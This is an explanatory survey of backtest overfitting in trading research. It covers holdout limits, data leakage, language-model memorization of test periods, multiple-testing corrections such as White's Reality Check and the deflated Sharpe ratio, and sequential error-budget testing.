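Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, give five reasons why holding back one part of the data is an unsatisfactory protection against overfitting:

1. If the data are public, the researcher has quite likely used the holdout already while developing the rule.
2. Even if not, an experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in that period.
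3. In a small sample, both parts are too short. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.
4. In a large sample, a conclusive holdout takes a lot of data away from development. Taking it from the end sacrifices the most recent data, and taking it from the beginning tests the rule on the least relevant data.
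5. A holdout takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried, so it can't show how overfitted the chosen one is.

The objections about public data and the researcher's knowledge are often correct in practice, but they apply only to holdouts that fail the criterion.

The number of trials does not raise the chance of a false positive in the holdout if the researcher uses it only once, after selection has ended. The rule is fixed by then, and the luck that got it selected is unrelated to the holdout returns. A worthless rule has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, whether it was chosen from two candidates or a million. This is why the walk-forward results in Nikolopoulos's simulations stayed at the level of noise, however many strategies he searched.

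The number of trials does affect how to interpret a pass. Suppose that only one in a hundred rules selected by a search has any merit, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and that each selected rule is tested on five years of held-out data. About 30% of the good rules pass, and so do 5% of the worthless ones. Out of 10,000 selected rules, about 30 good ones and 495 worthless ones pass, so a rule that passes still has a 94% chance of being worthless.

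Bailey and colleagues' strongest objections to a holdout are that its results are noisy and that it requires a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 at the 5% level, a researcher needs a holdout of about 25 years. The researcher can also use it only once, because changing the rule in response to the result turns those 25 years into development data.

### How future data leaks into a backtest

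Even when the holdout comes after all the training data, a program may use information that an investor would not have had at the time. Researchers call this leakage, and many ordinary steps in preparing data can cause it.

Programs usually rescale each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the stock market's price-earnings ratio averaged 15 until 2015 and 25 afterwards, so that its mean over the full sample is 20. A ratio of 17 in 2014 was high for the time, but a program that rescales with the full-sample mean treats it as low and may buy just before valuations rise. Calculating the mean from only past data prevents this.

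Survivorship bias comes from the list of assets. Suppose an investor could have bought ten stocks, of which two went bankrupt and eight gained 50%. The average return was 20%. A researcher who starts from a list of companies that exist today will find only the eight survivors and measure an average return of 50%.

Statistical agencies also revise economic data after publishing it. If an agency first reported growth of 0.5% and later changed the figure to −0.5%, a backtest that uses the revised figure may sell stocks on bad news that nobody had at the time. Publication delays cause a similar problem. An agency does not publish June's inflation rate until July, so a backtest should not use that rate for trades in June. A backtest can avoid both problems by using an archive of figures as first published, with their publication dates.

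A backtest may also trade at the price that produced the signal. Suppose a rule buys any stock that closes at least 5% down on the day, and the simulation buys at that closing price. An investor can't be sure of the signal until the market has closed. If the stock opens 1% higher the next morning, the backtest includes a gain the investor would have missed.

### Purging and embargo gaps

Overlapping labels leak information from the test set into the training set, even when the data are split by date. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. If the label is the return over the next 20 days, the labels for two consecutive days share 19 of their 20 daily returns. Cross-validation that assigns days to folds at random will put many consecutive days in different folds, so the model is trained on almost the same outcomes it is later tested on.

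Suppose a researcher has 1,000 days of data and holds back days 501 to 600 for testing. Each day's label covers the returns of the next 20 days, so the test labels cover the returns of days 502 to 620. Purging deletes every training day whose label includes any of those returns, here days 482 to 500 and 601 to 619. An embargo deletes more training days after the test period. If one input is volatility over the past 60 days, its values up to day 679 use returns from the test labels, so the researcher might also drop days 620 to 679.

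In a walk-forward test, all the training data come before the test period, so only the gap before the test period is necessary. An investor would have faced the same gap, since nobody at the close of day 501 could have known the full labels for days 482 to 500. Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, keep the gap the same length in every window so that nobody can tune it to improve the result. They add that positions left open at the end of one window can also carry information into the next.

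Ignoring time order sometimes makes little difference to a test's result. When Nikolopoulos forecast the daily volatility of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, cross-validation with random folds gave an R² of 0.212, compared with 0.211 for a walk-forward test.

### How much different leaks inflate results

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of several leaks by adding them one at a time to a clean simulation. They tested six kinds of model on 439 large US stocks and 186 large Chinese stocks, year by year from 2016 to 2024. Each simulated portfolio held the tenth of stocks with the highest scores. In the clean version, the models used data up to one day's close and traded at the next day's open. The table shows how much each leak added to the annual Sharpe ratio after costs. Without leaks, ridge regression (a regularized linear regression) had ratios of 0.68 in the US and 0.84 in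 China.

| Leak | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | Average of four more flexible models, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling averages that reach three days ahead | 19.43 | 21.70 | 12.10 |
| Trading at the day's open on data from later that day | 21.65 | 26.16 | 12.04 |
| Rescaling inputs with full-sample statistics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Measuring links between stocks with future returns | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
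| Trading at the close that produced the signal | −0.03 | −0.16 | 0.07 |

The two largest leaks give the models part of the return they are supposed to predict. They are the easiest to notice, because no real strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 20. A leak that adds 0.3 to the Sharpe ratio would be more dangerous, since the result would still look plausible. The other leaks have small effects in the table, but they could do more harm in other settings. Rescaling every stock's inputs by the same constants barely changes which stocks rank highest on a given day, but it could matter a lot for a market-timing rule that compares one forecast with a fixed threshold.

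Chan and Lee show that a leak can also make a strategy look worse, so a disappointing backtest may still contain one. They took fixed portfolio decisions for nine US sector funds and ten country funds from 2018 to 2025, and deliberately credited each new portfolio with the return from just before it could trade. For a rule that buys the funds with the largest recent losses, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to 0.06 among the sector funds and from 0.20 to −0.19 among the country funds. The rule's returns probably now included some of the losses that had triggered its purchases. A rule that buys funds with positive returns over the past year gained slightly from the same error and overtook a machine-learning model in the sector ranking.

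### Running the workflow on data with no pattern

Leaks can arise from how several steps interact, so reading the code may not reveal them. The audit by Nikolopoulos tests all the steps together by running the workflow on artificial data with no real pattern, and rejects the workflow if it finds a significant profit.

Nikolopoulos uses five kinds of artificial data. The first is pure noise with constant volatility. In the second, volatility switches between calm and turbulent states, and in the third it clusters over time. In the fourth, a common factor with an average return of zero drives all returns, to catch workflows that count exposure to a risk as skill. In the fifth, recorded prices bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes, which creates a pattern that no investor could exploit. He tests the workflow at the 1% level on each kind, so a sound workflow has at most a 5% chance of failing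 any of the tests. One weakness is that he takes the cut-offs from simulated runs of the workflow itself, so a leaky workflow could raise its own cut-offs. Taking them from a workflow known to be clean would avoid this.

The audit can also reveal behaviour that only looks like skill. Nikolopoulos trained a deep-learning model to trade the S&P 500 fund and found no significant gain over holding it. The model traded on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile ones, but this increase is not necessarily evidence that it recognised opportunities. On artificial data with volatility clustering and no predictable returns, the same program's activity also rose, from 69% to 79%. Larger swings in the inputs pushed more forecasts past the trading threshold, whether or not they contained any information.

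The audit uses artificial data, which contain no bankrupt companies, revised statistics or famous crashes, so it can't detect survivorship bias, data revisions or a researcher's hindsight. Walk-forward tests can also miss real patterns. Nikolopoulos planted patterns in ten years of simulated daily returns. When a tenth of every move larger than one standard deviation carried over to the next day, a simple trading rule detected the pattern 64% of the time. When a tenth of only those moves larger than three standard deviations carried over, it detected the pattern 5.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

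### Language models and the test period

Large language models create a leak in backtests even if every prompt uses only information available at the time. If a model's training text includes news from 2021, the model may already contain the outcomes of a backtest on 2021. The date at which the training text ends is the model's knowledge cutoff.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (*The Memorization Problem*, 2025) asked GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, for past economic figures without giving it any data. Its average error on the monthly US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months before the cutoff and 0.26 for months after it. They argue that nobody can measure such a model's forecasting ability on the earlier period, because a correct answer could come from either skill or recall. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the model might be imitating what a forecaster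 of the time would have said.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for the effect in trading results. They ran five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, on technology stocks in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The market rose about 13% to 14% in both. In the 2024 period, which came after GPT-4o's training cutoff, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and total returns 50% to 72% lower than in 2021.

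This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Half a year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely, and the five agents traded the same stocks at the same time. Ordinary overfitting by the agents' developers could also have caused a decline. Li and colleagues write that returns fall to "a statistical zero", but by their own figures the agents kept between a quarter and a half of their returns.

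Their other experiments test memory more directly. When they altered important inputs, such as by replacing price histories with random ones, the agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions, though an agent that always predicted a rise would keep all of them without remembering anything. They also trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Because the researchers deliberately included the test period in the training data, there is little doubt about what caused the gains.

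### Remedies for a model's memory

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore later events, does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 when judging whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after. For the few quarters after its training data actually ended, it was right 40% of the time.

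Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this remedy and two others with multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation rates and stock prices. They excluded from the score any figure a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, answered 76% correctly, compared with 27% for guessing. Telling it to answer as of an earlier date cut the share of answers it claimed to know already from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only to 75%. Asking the model what it knows is no safer, because it was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know.

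A more promising approach is to test only on data from after the cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that developers' stated cutoffs were generally conservative. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. But data from after the cutoff are scarce. A single year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, and developers often replace a model before a second year has passed. Some studies therefore report results from before the cutoff and use a short later period as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such a check has too little power to distinguish skill from memory. Later data should be the main test when there are enough of them.

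Masking means removing names and dates from a text so that the model can't identify the company or period, but it often fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of companies' earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call.

However, a model that can identify the period does not necessarily use that knowledge in its forecasts. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports that a newer model, gpt-6-luna, named the exact month from undated economic data and headlines in 81% of queries. Forecasts that relied on recalled figures should have repeated the errors in the model's recall, but its forecasts of consumer confidence showed no significant sign of this. This is good evidence against heavy use of recalled figures, but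 the model could still have drawn on vaguer knowledge, such as how a crisis ended.

Some researchers use the model only to measure features of a text. Sury argues in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that scoring how evasive an executive sounds depends much less on hindsight than predicting a share price does, although some contamination remains. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider even sentiment scores unsafe for texts from before the model's training cutoff. For example, a model might read a 2007 housing article as optimistic if its training data ended that year, but as negative if the data also covered the crash.

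Li and colleagues have the language model write trading code instead of choosing each trade. This stops the model from recalling an outcome when each trade is made. But a model trained on text about the boom in chip makers can still write a rule that favours them, so a test on the boom years fails the criterion's first condition.

The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the test period. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that their accuracy was close to guessing both before and after their cutoffs. The models don't appear to leak, but they also recalled almost nothing from the years they were trained on, so it remains unclear how well a large model with a strict cutoff would forecast.

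### Frozen rules and future returns

The strictest test applies a frozen rule to returns that have not happened yet. Before the test begins, the researcher deposits the code, settings, assumed costs, comparison strategy and end date somewhere that records the time. Because the rule is fixed before the returns exist, survivorship, data revisions and hindsight about the test period can't affect the result. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), several benchmarks already test language models this way, by asking about events that are still undecided.

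A frozen rule that relies on a commercial language model needs the same version of the model throughout, but the company that runs it may change or withdraw that version. Selection is also still possible with new data, because someone can start a hundred forward tests and report only the best. The public record must therefore include every test they started.

The main drawback of testing on future returns is the time it takes. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 needs about a year and a half of returns for an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. A rule with a ratio of 1 needs about six years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 25.

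## Correcting a result for the number of strategies tried

Few researchers can wait 25 years to test a strategy on new data, so they usually judge it on the same history that helped them choose it. Statisticians have developed several ways to correct for this, but all of them depend on a record of what the researcher tried, because no one can tell from a backtest alone whether it was the only one run or the best of a thousand.

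### White's Reality Check

One approach is to compare the winning strategy with the best result that luck would produce in the same search. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) shows how to do this. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or test a model. The null hypothesis is that even the best strategy in the search has no true advantage over a benchmark, which the researcher must specify.

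The Reality Check relies on the bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result could vary by resampling the data many times:

1. For every strategy and every day, subtract the benchmark's log return from the strategy's.
2. Average these differences over the n days, multiply by √n, and record the largest value that any strategy reaches.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, using the same days for every strategy.
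4. For each strategy, take its average difference in the artificial history, subtract its average difference in the real one, and multiply by √n. Record the largest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest value is at least as high as the real one.

The subtraction in step 4 removes each strategy's measured advantage, so the artificial histories show what the search would find if no strategy beat the benchmark. Drawing the same days for every strategy preserves the correlations between strategies. Two nearly identical strategies therefore count for little more than one, and there is no need to estimate an effective number of trials. Drawing blocks of consecutive days instead of single days preserves patterns such as volatility clustering.

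White tried the method on 3,654 forecasting models. He calculated 29 indicators, such as recent returns and gaps between moving averages, from past prices of the S&P 500, and fitted a regression for every set of three. The models forecast daily returns from June 1991 to May 1994. The best one got the market's direction right on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a forecast based only on the average past return. Its p-value is 0.0036 when it is tested as if it were the only model. The Reality Check gives a p-value of 0.204, so a search like this one would produce an equally good model by luck about one time in five.

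The simplest alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here 0.0036 × 3,654 is about 13, so the corrected p-value is capped at 1. The correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but it does not adjust for the overlap between models.

The Reality Check needs the daily results of every strategy tried, but a researcher can run it during a search by saving the largest value so far in the real data and in each artificial history, and updating these values after each new strategy. White points out that researchers in different places could extend one another's searches this way without revealing their strategies, provided they all use the same artificial histories.

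The test evaluates only the best strategy, so it can't identify others that also beat the benchmark. It is also conservative because it treats every strategy as though its true advantage were zero, even those that clearly lose to the benchmark. For example, a strategy that beats the benchmark by 2.5 standard errors has a p-value of about 0.006 on its own. If the researcher also tried 99 independent and equally volatile strategies, the p-value rises to about 0.46, even if all 99 lost badly.

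Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability makes two changes. It divides each strategy's advantage by its standard error, so that one very volatile strategy can't dominate the comparison. It also stops treating as a contender any strategy that trails the benchmark by more than a certain number of standard errors, about two for ten years of daily data. In the example, the p-value would fall back to about 0.006 if all 99 poor strategies were that far behind.

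### A century of technical trading rules

In 1992 Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron reported that 26 technical trading rules had all made money on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, between 1897 and 1986. Technical rules use only past prices and trading volumes. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) argued that correcting for 26 trials might not be enough, because traders had experimented with such rules for decades and textbooks mostly passed on the ones that had happened to work.

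They therefore applied the Reality Check to 7,846 rules, covering a wide range of what investors might have tried. Some rules bought when the price rose above its moving average or recent high, for example, and others followed trading volume. Each rule could hold the index, stay out of the market or sell short.

Their benchmark was staying out of the market. They used a return of zero as the benchmark for average returns and the interest rate on cash for Sharpe ratios. A rule could therefore pass the test without beating buy-and-hold.

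| Rule and period | Average return a year | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule of 1897–1986, in that period | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| The same rule in 1987–1996 | 2.8% | 0.322 | does not apply |
| Best rule of 1987–1996, chosen afterwards | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| Best rule for S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996, chosen afterwards | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

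The best rule of the first ninety years held the index when it was above its five-day average and sold it short when it was below. It passed the Reality Check easily, but over the next ten years its return was not significantly different from zero. Sullivan and colleagues also simulated an investor who switched every day to whichever rule had earned the most so far. This investor made 14.9% a year over the full century, but only 2.8% a year on the Dow from 1987 to 1996. On S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date), the investor lost 5.5% a year from 1984 to 1996.

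The best rule of the final decade is less impressive once one accounts for the search that found it. It made only six trades and held the index for about 95% of the decade, so most of its 14.4% return must have come from the rise in share prices.

The early success probably had more to do with how the backtest executed trades than with luck in the search. The rules traded at the same closing price that gave the signal, and some of the closing prices in the index may have been out of date. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the highest average return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%. The highest Sharpe ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.34, with a Reality Check p-value of 0.26. The five-day rule also traded about 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have eliminated its profit. The Reality Check corrects for the number of rules tried, but not for unrealistic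 prices or missing costs in the backtests.

### Higher hurdles for t-statistics

When nobody has the daily returns of every strategy that researchers have tried, which is often the case, a cruder correction is to raise the hurdle for t-statistics (Sharpe ratios times the square root of the number of years) above the conventional 2.0. *Backtesting*, an article by Harvey and Liu, explains that 2.0 is too low for someone who has tried a hundred variables, because some will pass by chance. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* credits Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) with showing that 2.0 is also too low for the academic literature as a whole, because researchers have published so many return-predicting factors. Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed a hurdle of 3.0 for new factors.

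The required t-statistic rises with the number of strategies tried. Under the Bonferroni correction, a hurdle of 3.0 keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5% for up to about 18 tests. The hurdle rises to about 3.5 for a hundred tests and about 4.1 for a thousand.

Harvey and Liu's article describes three ways of adjusting p-values for multiple tests. An investor can then convert the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. For example, a ratio of 1.5 over five years gives a t-statistic of 3.35 and a p-value of 0.0008. After a hundred trials, Bonferroni's correction raises the p-value to 0.08. A single strategy tested over the same period would have that p-value if its ratio were about 0.78, so by this measure the search accounts for roughly half of the measured ratio.

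Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) object that high hurdles discard many real effects. If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and twenty years of data, its t-statistic has a 59% chance of exceeding 2 but only a 22% chance of exceeding 3. Whether the higher hurdle is worth losing real strategies depends on how many candidates are real. The table shows how many of 1,000 strategies, some real and the rest worthless, would pass each hurdle.

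| Real strategies among the 1,000 | Pass a hurdle of 2 | Pass a hurdle of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 296 real, 11 worthless | 111 real, 1 worthless |
| 10 | 6 real, 23 worthless | 2 real, 1 worthless |

If half the candidates are good, the higher hurdle rejects 185 good strategies to avoid 10 bad ones. But most strategies that pass the lower hurdle are worthless if only one candidate in a hundred is good.

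Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen prefer to estimate many factors together. Their statistical model pulls every estimate towards zero, but it also uses evidence about one factor, including evidence from other countries, to support similar ones. Many related successes can therefore strengthen the case for a factor, whereas under a multiple-testing correction each additional factor is only another chance to be lucky. Their argument is strongest for factors that have an economic rationale and resemble factors that worked elsewhere. Trying thousands of arbitrary settings on one price series provides much less of this supporting evidence, and probably a much smaller share of those settings capture real effects.

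### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio raises the hurdle according to the search that actually took place. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for two sources of inflated performance: selection among many trials, and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The formula, which a blog post, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), writes out as a short program, is

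DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the winning strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, and T is the number of periods. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The threshold SR₀ is the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce. It equals the standard deviation of the ratios across all trials, multiplied by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

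Suppose a researcher tests 100 strategies whose annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is 2.53, so the threshold is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27. The best strategy has a ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. This ratio is about 0.23 above the threshold and has a standard error of about 0.45. The difference is therefore 0.52 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.70. With a threshold of zero, the same formula gives more than 0.999.

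The result depends heavily on the number of trials the researcher discloses. With the same spread of ratios, it would be 0.94 after 10 trials and 0.39 after 1,000. After 100 trials, the winning strategy would need a measured ratio of about 2.0 to reach 0.95.

Skewness and kurtosis matter most for strategies that, like selling insurance, earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot. If monthly returns have an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.5, a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 45% larger than it would be if the returns were normally distributed.

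The 0.70 is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the bar would have measured less than 1.5. People commonly misread it as a 70% probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds the bar, and *Backtesting and Validation* teaches students to interpret it as a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill". Calculating a probability of skill would require an assumption about how common good strategies are.

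The deflated ratio tests whether the winner's true ratio exceeds 1.27, so a value of 0.70 does not mean there is a 30% chance that luck explains the result. If all 100 strategies were worthless and independent, with ratios spread as in the example, the best would reach 1.5 about 13% of the time. The deflated ratio is a stricter test, since a strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would fall short of 1.27 but still be well worth having. It also treats the whole spread between trials as luck, even if some strategies really are better than others. A low value therefore means the backtest is weak evidence, but the strategy may still be good.

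The method needs only a few summary figures instead of every strategy's daily returns, but those figures give little information about how the trials overlap. A researcher who enters 8,800 near-copies as 8,800 independent trials will overstate the multiplier, while one who guesses a low effective number of trials can make almost any winning strategy pass.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

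Bailey and colleagues developed a measure of the selection process as a whole. The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, is the probability that the strategy with the best in-sample result will do worse than the median strategy out-of-sample. They estimate it by splitting the same history many times:

1. Put the daily profits and losses of all N trials in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each strategy.
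2. Cut the rows into S equal blocks of consecutive days, where S is even.
3. List every way of choosing half the blocks. The chosen blocks form the in-sample half, and the others form the out-of-sample half.
4. For each split, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the in-sample half.
5. Rank that strategy against all the others in the out-of-sample half.
6. The PBO is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median.

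Four blocks give six splits. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most purposes, which gives 12,870 splits (the preprint misprints this as 12,780). With four years of daily data, each of the 16 blocks covers a quarter of a year.

The best rule in their seasonal search on random prices had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. To show what the PBO adds, they repeated the search on prices with a real pattern, raising the average return on the first five trading days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule then bought on the first day and held for four days, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. The two ratios are similar, but the PBO was 55% for the random prices and 13% for the prices with a real pattern. The rules that did best in-sample lost money in 53% of the out-of-sample halves in the first case and in 13% in the second.

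They also simulated 100 strategies, of which 99 had a Sharpe ratio of zero, and varied the quality of the remaining one.

| Sharpe ratio of the remaining strategy | PBO with 1,000 days | PBO with 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 |

More data and a better strategy both reduce the PBO, as they should. But the values close to 1 arise because Bailey and colleagues adjusted every worthless strategy so that its ratio over the full history was exactly zero. This forces a gain in one half to become a loss in the other, as in their random walks with a fixed overall return. With ordinary noise, which has no such constraint, the winner of one half is equally likely to finish above or below the median in the other, so the PBO of a worthless search should average about 0.5, which is consistent with the 55% for the random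 walk.

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if its PBO is above 0.05, but the PBO is not a p-value. A p-value from a sound test falls below 0.05 in only 5% of worthless searches, and they derive no such guarantee for the PBO. They also calculate that 12,870 splits give an estimation error below 0.01, using a formula that assumes independent observations. The splits all reuse the same few years, so the PBO could be quite different in another period.

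The PBO compares the selected rule with the median rule, so it can be low even when the selected rule loses to the index. Suppose the index returns 8% a year, one rule steadily earns 4%, and 99 other rules earn 1%, all with similar volatility. The 4% rule ranks first in every in-sample and out-of-sample half, so the PBO is zero, although every rule earns less than the index. To compare the winner with the index, a researcher can run the Reality Check with buy-and-hold as the benchmark.

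A high PBO can be misleading too. If all the strategies are good and perform about equally well, the in-sample winner will often finish below the median of the others out of sample, even though an investor would do well with any of them. Bailey and colleagues also warn that leaving out failed trials distorts the result, as does adding hopeless ones, which make the winner rank higher. If an optimiser improves a strategy in steps, the table should include only the final version.

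The PBO measures overfitting from the choice between strategies, not from the fitting of each one, and this is a problem for machine-learning models. Suppose a researcher fits 50 models on the whole history, then enters their profits in the table. A very flexible model will have fitted the noise in every block, so it may rank first in both halves of every split and give a PBO near zero. The profits in the table should therefore come from walk-forward tests.

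### Testing continuously with a fixed error budget

An automated research program may propose new rules every day, drop the weak ones, and keep checking the others until one looks significant. A correction designed for a fixed list of strategies and a fixed end date does not account for this. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Promote that does. It keeps the probability that the program will ever approve a worthless rule below a set limit, such as 5%, however many rules the program proposes and however often it checks them.

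The test treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Each rule starts with one unit of imaginary wealth. Every day, the test stakes a fraction of it on the rule making money after costs. The day's score is the rule's net return divided by a scale set in advance, and limited to between −1 and 1. With a stake of 10% and a score of 0.5, the wealth grows by 5%. If the rule has no edge, its expected score is zero or less, so the wealth is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the researcher checks the wealth every day and stops at any time.

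To cover several rules, the program divides its 5% between them. With 24 rules and equal shares, each has to reach 24/0.05, or 480 units. A program that expects to invent more rules later can keep some of the budget in reserve. Three conditions prevent it from getting extra chances for free:

- It must record a rule's full code and settings before the first return that counts as evidence.
- A changed rule is a new rule, which starts again at one unit and needs its own share of the budget.
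- Abandoning a rule does not return its share, because the rule has already had a chance to succeed by luck.

Benhamou and colleagues tried the method on 24 combinations of an asset and a calendar rule, such as trading at the turn of the month or on Mondays. They created 3,000 histories without a real pattern by randomly keeping or reversing the sign of each day's actual return. When an ordinary test at the 5% level was repeated as the data came in, at least one rule passed in 94.5% of these histories. No rule passed the budgeted test in any of them.

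They also had programs use recent success to choose promising candidates from streams of coin flips, registering up to 12 over time. Repeated ordinary tests led to a false discovery in 93% of 3,000 such programs. The figure was 18% when each candidate had its own limit of 20 units but there was no shared budget, and 1.8% with the shared budget.

This protection makes real effects slower to detect. In simulations with a real effect added to the returns, the budgeted test needed a strong effect and many years of data to detect it. The simulations covered 2,868 trading days, or a little over eleven years.

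| Added return a year, before costs | Share of histories in which the test found it | Median trading days until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 |
| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 |

Most of the delay comes from the strict error limit, since applying the same limit only on the last day detected the 14.4% effect slightly less often, in 67.1% of histories. The method also made no false discoveries in 3,000 histories, although it allows 5%, which suggests that it was stricter than necessary here.

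No rule passed on actual market data from January 2015 to May 2026. The highest wealth any rule reached was 1.93 units, far below the required 480. The test rarely detects moderate effects, so this result alone is weak evidence against the rules. But only two of the 24 made money on average after costs, and the better one earned less than 0.1% a year. By contrast, a rule passed the repeated ordinary test in January 2016 but lost an average of 0.9% a year over the full period.

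The guarantee covers only rules that never had an edge. A rule may pass because of profits it made years ago, even though it has since stopped working. Benhamou and colleagues therefore recommend that approvals expire, and that each renewal use new returns and a new share of the budget.

### Correcting a search while it runs

Language models can now run the whole search, proposing a strategy, reading its backtest and revising it a hundred times in about an hour. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested the effect of making such a system apply a correction during the search. In the gated searches, the system could certify a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded the best ratio expected among worthless strategies, given the number of trials so far and the spread of their results. The ungated searches reported their best strategy without this test.

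He ran 53 searches with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, most of them limited to 100 candidate strategies. The strategies traded either 453 US stocks or 39 exchange-traded funds. The gate certified a strategy in only one of the 37 searches that used it, while all 16 searches without it returned a strategy. For every strategy selected, with or without the gate, the 95% confidence interval for the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio included zero. The certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

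The gate did not lead to better strategies, but it stopped the system from presenting weak ones as discoveries. It is unknown whether the gate would also have rejected good strategies, because Gençay did not plant any real pattern for the searches to find. The out-of-sample results can't settle this either, because the intervals typically extended about 0.9 on each side of the estimate, wide enough that some of the rejected strategies could have had a respectable true ratio.

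The gate also rejected more than expected from its formula alone. If the trials were independent noise, the best of a hundred would exceed its expected value more than 40% of the time. One likely reason is that the trials overlapped heavily, but the gate counted each in full. By one measure, a hundred candidates were equivalent to six to eight independent streams of returns. Gençay estimates that using the effective number of trials would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

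The correction can also save money by ending a search early. In three of the 37 gated searches, the system stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the search's best result for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials, at about a twelfth of the usual budget, without certifying any strategy.

A search can influence a threshold calculated from its own trials, even if no one intends it to. The threshold therefore needs safeguards that the researcher sets before the search begins, and a complete record of the trials that someone else can check.

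## Why buy-and-hold, and not zero, is the usual benchmark

A strategy that survives a correction for the number of trials has beaten only the benchmark the researcher chose. Sullivan and colleagues, for example, compared technical rules only with staying out of the market. For strategies that trade a stock index, the usual benchmark is buy-and-hold, which means buying the index at the start of the test, reinvesting the dividends and holding until the end.

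### The argument for buy-and-hold

The argument has three premises:

1. Stocks have earned more than cash on average.
2. A rule that often holds stocks earns part of that difference without any skill.
3. The investor could have earned the same part by simply holding stocks.

If all three are true, only a rule's performance against the simple holding is evidence that it works, not its profit over cash.

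US history supports the premise that stocks beat cash. *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules* (Allen and Karjalainen, 1999) gives figures for the S&P 500 that show it rising from 17 in early 1928 to 615 at the end of 1995, or about 5.4% a year. Dividends added roughly four percentage points a year. Treasury bills, the short-term government debt that researchers usually treat as cash, paid less than 4% a year.

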